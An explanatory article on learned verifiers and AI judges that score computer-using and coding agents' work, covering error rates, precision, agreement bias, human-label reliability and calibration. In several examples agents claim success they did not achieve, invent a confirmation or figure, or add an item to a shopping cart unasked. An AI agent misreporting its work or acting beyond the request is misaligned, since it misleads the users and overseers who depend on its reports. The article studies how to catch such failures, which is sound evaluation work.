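# Learned verifiers of AI agents' work: errors, calibration and over-optimisation

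## What is a verifier model, and how does it judge an agent's work?

A verifier model is a machine-learning model that reads the record of what an AI agent did and judges whether the agent completed its task. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday at seven through the booking site Resy. The agent works through a few dozen pages and menus in a browser, then reports that the table is booked. This report doesn't prove that the task was done. The agent may have filled in the form without submitting it, picked the wrong Friday, or met a login page and made up the confirmation. It may also have booked the right table through OpenTable, in which case whether it succeeded depends on what the user cares about. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raise this case in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* and propose judging by the user's primary intent. They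 assume that someone who wants a table will usually accept another platform but not an unrequested purchase or an invented result.

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicks, commands or code edits. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: every action, every observation (screenshots, command output, error messages) and the final answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what it does, and a success rate describes that distribution on some set of tasks.

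The true outcome of an attempt is whether the agent completed the task as the user intended, for example whether the restaurant actually has the reservation. The trajectory is only evidence of that outcome, and the agent's own report is weaker evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a verification system for computer-using agents, never accepts this report alone as proof. In one case, the task called for one video on a phone and the agent recorded three. Two automatic judges passed the run, and only checking the phone's media store revealed the error.

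### Three ways to build a judge

A reward model learns from comparisons. People read two outputs for the same prompt x and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to give each output a score r that accounts for their choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training loss from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B at σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising, averaged over all pairs,

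loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen output scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when the rejected output scores 3 points higher.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing and a score of zero has no fixed meaning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) therefore set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The lack of a fixed zero is a handicap when judging task completion, because one of two failed bookings will still score higher than the other, and its score won't show that both failed.

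A verifier trained on success labels does not have this problem, because each example carries its own label and needs no partner. If s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and q is the predicted probability of success, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)],

which punishes a confident wrong prediction heavily. The idea goes back to school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. The labels had a flaw that the authors pointed out themselves: some solutions reach the right answer by bad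 reasoning, and those went into the training data as correct.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, carried the method over to agents that fix bugs. They collected 2,438 real tasks from eleven Python projects, let agents attempt them, and ran each project's tests to see which attempts had worked. With 1,318 successful trajectories and as many failed ones they fine-tuned a language model to read a trajectory and answer YES or NO. To get a score they did not take the answer itself. They took the probabilities that the model gave to the two words and computed

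score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to YES, 0.2 to NO and the rest to other words thus gives a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with training sets of up to 100,000 trajectories. The score can be read as a probability of success only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 75% of the trajectories that score 0.75 did succeed.

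The third design needs no training. A developer writes instructions, adds the task and the trajectory, and prompts a general-purpose language model for a verdict. The contents of the prompt vary, as they do among the judges of web agents that Rosset and colleagues compare. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge receives the full list of actions and a few relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, which the agent may have invented. Rosset and colleagues' own Universal Verifier first produces a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements, from the task alone, and then selects screenshots for each requirement.

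Prompted judges can give finer scores than yes or no. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for a grade on a 20-step scale, then averages all the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Taking only the most likely grade produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An example in the paper shows why the judge needs the whole trajectory. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its result, and both attempts produced a faster query. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, the agent created a new database and never compared the outputs on the one it had been given.

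An untrained judge can also be nearly useless. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,704 failed coding trajectories, and it rejected only 51. After training, it rejected 64% of the same trajectories. Their trained verifier generates an explanation before its YES or NO, as a prompted judge might, so the two designs overlap.

### Checks by program, and credit for the steps

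If the user had wanted a bug fixed instead of a table booked, a test suite might have been enough to judge the agent's work. An executable check is a program, such as a set of tests or a database query, that decides success by fixed rules. It takes little compute, returns the same result every time, and is unaffected by a confident closing message from the agent. Model judges are less consistent. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI report that their own production judge gave three byte-identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

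Executable checks test only what their author thought of, which sometimes makes them too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual review of the scripts' verdicts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The review found no failures among the trajectories that the scripts had accepted, but two annotators found 37 and 35 successes among those that the scripts had rejected. In some, the agent had used shell commands where the script's author expected clicks. In another, it had added a column at position D, while the script checked only column C. Checks can also be too lax. Shi and colleagues corrupted the most important number in each of 38 office documents, and none of the 38 model-written checks failed the corrupted version. Tests taken from real software projects are often too specific, according to Shum and colleagues, and some have nothing to do with the bug in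 question.

Someone also has to write an executable check for every task, and the developer of a booking agent usually has no access to the restaurant's reservation system. This is the main reason to want a learned verifier. But learned verifiers often get their training labels from executable checks, as Pan and colleagues' did, so a mistake in the checks becomes a mistake in the labels.

Judges also differ in what they give credit for. An outcome judgement covers only whether the agent reached the goal, while a process judgement scores the steps it took. In mathematics, a process reward model is trained on a label for each line of reasoning, with the cross-entropy loss above applied to each line. For computer-using agents, Rosset and colleagues define the process score as the points earned on the rubric divided by the points available, leaving out requirements that turned out not to apply.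 The two judgements can disagree and both be correct. For example, an agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login page gets full process credit, even though it fails to get the user what they wanted. The outcome judgement is the one that measures whether the agent completed its task, even if the verifier examines every step to reach it.

### What the verdicts are for

Developers use verdicts in four ways. The simplest is to measure an agent's success rate, reported as the share of its trajectories that are accepted. The choice of judge can affect this rate as much as the choice of agent. Rosset and colleagues scored the same GPT-5 agent on WebVoyager tasks with two judges, and its success rate was 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge but 71.0% with the Universal Verifier.

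Verdicts are also used to choose which trajectories an agent trains on. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline for computer-using agents that keeps a trajectory from the live web only if its rubric score reaches 0.8. On synthetic sites, the developers control the database, so for tasks that call for changes, a program lists every row that changed and a language model judges whether these are exactly the changes the task required. Even a small filtered dataset can improve a model substantially. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 491 trajectories that had passed the tests, and its success rate on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-Bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

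A third use is best-of-n selection, in which the agent makes n attempts at a task and the developer keeps the one the verifier scores highest. With 16 attempts per task, Pan and colleagues' verifier raised the success rate from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 was correct on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

The last use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, the verifier scores the trajectory, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely. Shum and colleagues report that the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified was 3 percentage points higher when their verifier contributed to the reward than when the reward came from tests alone.

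These uses place different requirements on a verifier. Best-of-n only requires it to rank attempts at the same task correctly, so scoring every attempt too high does no harm if the order is right. Measurement and filtering require a threshold that means the same thing across tasks.

### Error rates and precision

Once a threshold turns scores into verdicts, a verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of failed trajectories that it accepts. Its false negative rate is the share of successful trajectories that it rejects, and its true positive rate, t, is the share that it accepts. Someone about to rely on an accepted trajectory needs to know the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted trajectories that truly succeeded.

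The answer depends on the agent. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, then accepted successes make up a share pt of all attempts. The agent fails on a share 1 − p, and accepted failures make up (1 − p)f. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Take a verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 and let it judge 1,000 attempts by each of three agents.

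| Agent's true success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Success rate by the verifier's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 480 | 80 | 86% | 56% |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 38% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 23% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Its acceptances are fairly reliable for the strongest agent, but five out of six are wrong for the weakest, because that agent produces many more failures that the verifier could wrongly accept. These errors also distort the measured success rate in the last column, where an agent that succeeds one time in twenty appears to succeed nearly one time in four.

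For weak agents and hard tasks, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. If the verifier in the bottom row accepted every success, its precision would rise only from 17% to 21%. With t still at 0.8, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 20% to about 2.5% to match the middle row's precision of 63%.

Sun and colleagues tested a simple judge on two benchmarks. The judge was a single call to a language model, given the instruction and the final screenshot. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, the agent succeeded 44% of the time, and the judge had a true positive rate of 75%, a false positive rate of 28% and a precision of 68%. On the scientific software of ScienceBoard, an agent built on the same language model succeeded 24% of the time, and the judge had a true positive rate of 60%, a slightly lower false positive rate of 25% and a precision of only 43%. Most of the drop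 in precision comes from the agent's lower success rate, since the formula gives about 46% for ScienceBoard even with the judge's OSWorld error rates.

Verifiers are probably somewhat more accurate than the OSWorld figure suggests, because it treats the verdicts of the benchmark's own scripts as the truth. When Sun and colleagues checked 28 apparent false positives of their own verifier on OSWorld, they concluded that the agent had succeeded in about 18 of them and the script was wrong.

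## How often do verifiers misjudge agents, and why?

To measure a verifier's errors, researchers need to know which trajectories really succeeded. The benchmarks' own scripts are wrong too often to show this, so several groups have had people label agents' trajectories by hand.

### Error rates on web, desktop and mobile tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from shopping and forum posts to office work on the business platform ServiceNow. Six experts who research web agents studied the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

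None of the 12 automatic judges tested on these labels reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o prompted with a text version of the final web page, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful trajectories. The worst, NNetNav, rates a summary of the changes on the page from 1 to 5. Its precision was 52.5%, so nearly half of the trajectories it accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successes. For example, one task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule accepts "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence containing that name.

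Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own versions of common kinds of website, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33%. But the Qwen2.5-VL agent scored higher under both the GPT-4o judge (53% to 50%) and the benchmark's rules (30% to 26%).

Precision was low partly because the agents failed so often. The experts had labelled only 27% of the trajectories as successes, by Rosset and colleagues' count. The best judge's figures imply that, at that success rate, it accepted roughly 14% of the failures. With the same error rates, its precision would have been about 86% if half of the trajectories had been successes.

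*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, has human labels for 272 desktop trajectories from OSWorld, of which 139 succeeded. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9%, clearly higher than that of the web judges. However, it accepted 16.5% of the failures, slightly more than the GPT-4o judge did, and only 77.0% of the successes. Combining three judge set-ups and issuing a verdict only when all three agreed raised precision to 89.8% but left about a third of the trajectories without a verdict.

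Judges built on newer language models are stricter than earlier ones and reject more successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares recent judges on 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories. The judges that generate text had a precision of 77–89%, above the old ceiling of 70%, but accepted only 35–65% of the successes. Kev-4B, a small model built to make decisions directly, accepted 88% of them with a precision of 65%. None of these judges received screenshots, which may explain why they rejected some successes.

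Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge to match human judgement more closely by controlling what the model sees. They designed it for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A language model first lists the key points that the task requires. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold. It judges the outcome from the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. Xue and colleagues left out the agent's final answer partly because some agents don't give one. WebJudge agreed with human labels about 85% of the time, and its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average.

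The extra steps don't always make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test on 931 trajectories from mobile apps, with GPT-5-mini as the base model. WebJudge was right 87.6% of the time, while a much simpler judge was right 90.8% of the time. WebJudge also used 20 times as many tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes.

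*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 trajectories from the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, each labelled by three people. The models accepted failures far more often than they rejected successes, especially when the agent had declared the task complete. On a subset of 284 hard cases, most of which the annotators had initially disagreed on, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

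### Where the errors come from

Judges often accept an agent's account of what happened without checking it. In one AgentRewardBench task, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The GPT-4o judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the trajectory as successful. In another task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted that description.

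Screenshots would have exposed both errors, but a judge with screenshots can still miss the one that reveals a mistake. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that looked up an image-captioning model and reported that the model had improved a standard captioning score by 6.2%. The abstract the agent had opened gave the figure as 2.8%. To catch this, a judge has to examine the screenshot of the abstract, which may be one of dozens.

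Giving the judge every screenshot can also make it less accurate. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) always included the decisive screenshot, then added more and more images from the same trajectory, and the judge's accuracy fell. Noise images that took up the same number of tokens did not have this effect. The judge therefore probably became less accurate because other screens also looked relevant, not because the input was longer.

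Sometimes screenshots don't show whether the agent succeeded. In one desktop task, the agent compressed an image to under 600 KB in the image editor GIMP, as asked, but the file size never appeared on the screen. A verifier that can act in the environment could look up the size, but it also has to learn what to check. Sun and colleagues, who built the VeriCUA system, found that untrained judges of very different sizes all reached only 68–70% agreement when they could run such checks.

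The Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 of the errors GLM-4.5V made as a judge on *CUARewardBench* by cause. Faulty reasoning was the most common at 36%, ahead of misread screenshots at 30%. In one case, the agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma. The judge first identified this as correct, then reversed its conclusion over a long chain of reasoning. Another 15% of the errors came from missing knowledge of the software. In one of these, a user asked for larger text and the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge failed to distinguish the two, which have separate settings in Ubuntu.

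A judge that works from a rubric can also fail an agent for not doing things the user never asked for. Rosset and colleagues describe a user who wanted to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of their rubric generator added requirements for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With a rubric limited to the request, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

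Other disagreements come from ambiguous requests. If a user asks where the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 will take place, an answer that leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City may be complete for one user and wrong for another. Seeing more of the agent's trajectory won't resolve this, because the right judgment depends on what the user needed to know.

Side effects are harder still to anticipate, because a rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong. In one case, a user wanted to compare Amazon's and AutoZone's shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent added the sensor to the shopping cart without being asked. A judge that checks only whether the comparison is correct would pass this trajectory. Asking a judge directly about side effects did not work well on AgentRewardBench. Experts found side effects in only about 7% of the trajectories that a GPT-4o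 mini judge flagged for them, with the exact figure depending on the judge's input.

### Agreement bias and a two-step remedy

Some judges detect evidence of a failure and then produce reasoning that excuses it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias, a strong tendency of models to favour whatever is in their input. For a verifier, that means approving whatever the agent did. They tested judges on more than 1,200 trajectories from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that require visual understanding, and took the true outcomes from the benchmarks' scripts.

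On VisualWebArena, five ordinary models accepted 46–50% of failed trajectories, despite reasoning step by step before each verdict. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts made almost no difference. Task-specific instructions on what to check reduced the false positive rate only to 41%. Models trained to reason at length did better but still accepted about 35%. A preference for a model's own writing does not fully explain this bias towards acceptance, because the judges often assessed agents built on quite different models, and much of their input came from the websites.

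Andrade and colleagues noticed that the same models could describe a successful attempt quite well before seeing the agent's. Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, has two steps. First the model receives only the task and any context needed to understand it, such as the initial screenshot, and describes what success would involve. Then it receives the trajectory and judges it with this description in its input. Combining the steps works less well, because the model tends to fit its description to what the agent did.

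With Gemini 2.5 as the judge, the method cut the false positive rate on VisualWebArena from 46% to 23%. The true positive rate also fell, from 89% to 75%, but overall accuracy rose from 69% to 76%. The agent succeeded on 43% of the tasks according to the scripts, so these rates imply that precision rose from 59% to 71%. They also imply that the share of tasks the judge marked as successful fell from 64% to 45%, close to the scripts' 43%. On OSWorld, accuracy rose from 65% to 82%.

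Whether a rejection is an error sometimes depends on what counts as success. Suppose an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of some kind buys the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest. The script passes this trajectory, but the two-step judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices. The rejection is an error if success means only that the user got the cheapest product. Sun and colleagues had the OSReward trajectories annotated to a stricter standard, which counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it in the environment.

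The two-step verifier also helped while agents were still working. Andrade and colleagues had a verifier check the trajectory whenever the agent tried to stop, and give feedback on what was missing. The agent's success rate on VisualWebArena stayed at 46% with an ordinary verifier but rose to 50% with the two-step verifier, because the agent got criticism on attempts that the ordinary verifier would have approved.

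### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, designed their Universal Verifier to deal with most of these causes separately. Take the task of finding the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buying it on Amazon. The verifier goes through the following steps:

1. A language model writes the rubric from the task alone. The requirements include identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission. The model marks any requirement that applies only under some condition.
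2. The model scores the rubric from the agent's actions and text, without screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every requirement. In the example, screenshots 8 and 9 were the most relevant to identifying the product and screenshot 13 to buying it.
4. For each requirement, it extracts evidence from the few screenshots with the highest ratings.
5. It compares the rubric's assumptions with this evidence and drops conditional requirements that turned out not to apply.
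6. It scores the rubric again, this time with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed. The agent lost a point here for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". A large difference from the score in step 2 can reveal an invented claim.
7. It searches the trajectory for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
8. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and then locates and classifies the agent's errors.

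This takes many model calls, such as 65 calls for a trajectory with 47 screenshots and three requirements. The developers can also run steps 6 to 8 several times and take the median rubric score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of labelled trajectories from Fara-7B, a small computer-using agent. In-house experts labelled 140 trajectories, which the developers used to improve the verifier. Outside annotators labelled another 106, from tasks in Online-Mind2Web. The outside annotators' set is the fairer test, because a verifier usually scores better on the labels it was tuned on.

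| Judge and base model | False positive rate, internal | False negative rate, internal | False positive rate, external | False negative rate, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

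The Universal Verifier had the lowest false positive rate on both sets, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful trajectories. The published rates imply that only about one in six of the external trajectories succeeded, so even with a false positive rate of 0.08, only a little over 60% of the trajectories the verifier accepted had succeeded.

Replacing the base model in the older judges with GPT-5.2 cut their false positives sharply but raised their false negatives. Rosset and colleagues' own tests with other base models only partly support their conclusion that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. With GPT-4o throughout, its false positive rate on the internal set was 0.36, not far below the 0.45 of WebVoyager's judge with the same model. The Universal Verifier also rejected fewer successes, so it agreed better with the human labels overall. The design therefore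 makes a verifier more accurate, but the base model has a large effect on how strict it is.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Human annotators also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. On AgentRewardBench, a second annotator agreed with the original label 89.3% of the time for one agent's WebArena trajectories. On the external set of CUAVerifierBench, two annotators agreed on the outcome only 79.6% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's κ,

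κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' κ was 0.57, which is usually considered moderate.

Another weakness of the external labels is that annotators could change them after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The error rates of 0.08 and 0.31 come from these final labels. Against the labels annotators gave before seeing the verifier's output, its false positive rate was 0.05, but its false negative rate was 0.62, meaning it rejected most of the trajectories they had initially judged successful.

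The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, and 33 of the new judgements matched the verifier's. The published rates imply that the number of trajectories judged successful fell from about 30 to about 17 out of 106.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters, and the annotator was inclined to trust the result, but the verifier had found a cheaper car in the same list. However, people may also defer to a detailed explanation that is wrong, and the experiment can't separate this effect from real corrections.

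This affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. The verifier's κ was 0.58 on the second-stage labels, similar to the agreement between annotators. On the independent labels its κ was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators.

Expert labels can also be wrong. One of Rosset and colleagues' experts reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the original annotators had labelled successes, and judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. With a sample of 30, the share of success labels that are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and the reviewer applied the team's own guidelines, which may be stricter than the original ones. Still, if many of the labelled successes are really failures, scoring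 judges against these labels overrates those that accept the failures compared with stricter judges that correctly reject them.

On hard cases, people are no longer clearly better than the best judges. Wan and colleagues compared a human expert with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, on 278 tasks selected because the screenshots left the outcome unclear. Measured against the benchmark's labels, the expert had a precision of 80.3% and accepted 84.1% of the successes. Codex was stricter, with a precision of 87.2%, and accepted 70.3% of the successes.

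### Correcting a measured success rate

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct the success rate it reports. For an agent with a true success rate p, the observed rate is the denominator of the precision formula,

observed = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed − f) / (t − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In practice nobody knows t and f exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from human-labelled examples.

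WebJudge accepted 62% of a GPT-5 agent's attempts on Online-Mind2Web. On the 106 external trajectories, it accepted 88% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Correcting for those acceptance rates gives the agent a success rate of (0.62 − 0.40) / (0.88 − 0.40) ≈ 46%.

This estimate is sensitive to errors in the inputs. Because t − f is 0.48, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the result by about two points. If f were 0.35 instead of 0.40, the estimate would be 51%, and if f were 0.45, it would be 40%. The sensitivity increases as f approaches t, because a verifier that accepts failures almost as often as successes barely distinguishes between them.

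A more serious problem is that the values of t and f in the example came from trajectories by Fara-7B but were applied to GPT-5. The table below uses the same 106 trajectories to correct four success rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on Online-Mind2Web.

| Agent | Judge | Observed | t | f | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | WebJudge | 62.0% | 0.88 | 0.40 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Universal Verifier | 48.6% | 0.69 | 0.08 | 67% |
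| Fara-7B | WebJudge | 32.2% | 0.88 | 0.40 | −16% |
| Fara-7B | Universal Verifier | 15.8% | 0.69 | 0.08 | 13% |

If the error rates held everywhere, the two judges' corrected figures for each agent would be about the same, but for GPT-5 they differ by 21 points. WebJudge's corrected figure for Fara-7B is impossible, because a judge that accepts 40% of failures and a larger share of successes can't accept only 32% of all attempts. The 106 labelled trajectories were evidently not typical even of the same agent on the same benchmark. Some of the discrepancy is also due to chance, since the estimates of t are based on fewer than 20 successes.

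A verifier's error rates differ between agents because agents fail in different ways. Rosset and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts with the Universal Verifier's on trajectories from Fara-7B and GPT-5. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are treated as correct, WebJudge accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% of GPT-5's. A likely reason is that a stronger agent's failures look more like successes, with most of the task done properly and one condition missed. A developer who used WebJudge's rates on Fara-7B (t = 0.83 and f = 0.23) to correct GPT-5's success rate would overestimate it at 65%, compared with 49% by the Universal Verifier's count.

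*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in its judge's false-positive rate. The judge looks for rule-breaking by agents in simulated security tests, so a false positive is a compliant trajectory flagged as a violation. The judge wrongly flagged 35% of the compliant trajectories in the 100-trajectory calibration set, but 9.5% of those in a new, expert-checked sample from the agents under evaluation. Caldwell and colleagues used the 9.5% rate to correct for false positives. The 35% rate would have produced a negative violation rate for Claude Opus 4.8, because the judge had flagged only 23% of the trajectories it reviewed for that model.

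*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the assumption behind reusing t and f "judge invariance", meaning that the judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses. Developers can avoid relying on it by labelling a random sample of the agent's own trajectories. With such a sample they can also use a different correction, PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

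estimate = success rate in the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance rate on the unlabelled trajectories − acceptance rate on the labelled sample).

The factor λ sets the weight given to the verifier's verdicts and is chosen to reduce the estimate's variance. Suppose people find that 45 of 100 labelled attempts succeeded, while the verifier accepts 60 of those 100 and 62% of the unlabelled attempts. With λ = 1, the estimate is 45% + (62% − 60%) = 47%. The verifier's leniency largely cancels out because it affects both acceptance rates in the same way.

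## When can a verifier's score be read as a probability?

The corrections above use only accept-or-reject verdicts, but most verifiers also produce a score. If that score were a reliable probability, developers would not need the corrections, because the average score over an agent's trajectories would equal its success rate. They would not have to choose a threshold or estimate error rates. They could also use each trajectory's probability of success to decide how to handle it, for example by having a person check everything that scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

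Scores with this property are calibrated. If S is the score and Y is the true outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), a verifier is calibrated when, for every value a between 0 and 1,

P(Y = 1 | S = a) = a.

The condition applies to groups of trajectories. A single finished trajectory has already succeeded or failed, so a score of 0.8 means only that it belongs to a group in which four out of five trajectories succeeded.

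### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n trajectories into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of successes there. If bin b holds n_b trajectories,

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / n) × |average score in b − success rate in b|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome,

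Brier = average of (S − Y)².

Lower is better for both. Neither measures only ranking, so researchers use the AUC for that. The AUC is an average over every pair of one success and one failure, where a pair counts as 1 if the success has the higher score, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

The table shows three invented verifiers that scored the same ten trajectories, of which four succeeded.

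| Trajectory | Outcome | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | success | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | success | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | success | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | failure | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | failure | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | failure | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | failure | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | failure | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
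| 10 | failure | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **AUC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **ECE** | | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Brier** | | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Verifier A ranks perfectly, so it would be ideal for best-of-n selection. But its average score is 0.86, while the success rate is 0.40. With bins of width 0.1, the four successes fall in the top bin, where the average score of 0.95 is 0.05 too low. The next two bins contain three failures each and no successes, so their average scores of 0.86 and 0.74 are also their errors. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.50.

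Verifier B scores every trajectory at the base rate, the overall share of successes, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell trajectories apart. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model can get a low ECE by collapsing in this way. A low ECE therefore means little without a measure of how well the verifier ranks trajectories. Verifier C is also calibrated, but its scores give some information about which trajectories succeeded. Three of the five it scored 0.6 succeeded, compared with one of the five it scored 0.2.

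The Brier score favours C because it penalises both faults. If a trajectory's true chance of success is p and the verifier outputs q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when q = p, so outputting the true probability does best on average. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The second term remains even under perfect calibration and accounts for all of C's 0.20.

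In real verifiers, too, better ranking does not always come with better calibration. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) measured both for scores given after each step of an agent's work. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one verifier had an AUC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.184. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, another verifier had a lower AUC of 0.60 but a much lower ECE of 0.053.

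### Scores learned from comparisons

Reward models trained on pairs have no reason to be calibrated for success. Their scores have no fixed zero, as explained earlier, and the zero point can even differ from one prompt to the next. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends only on the prompt x. Then

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

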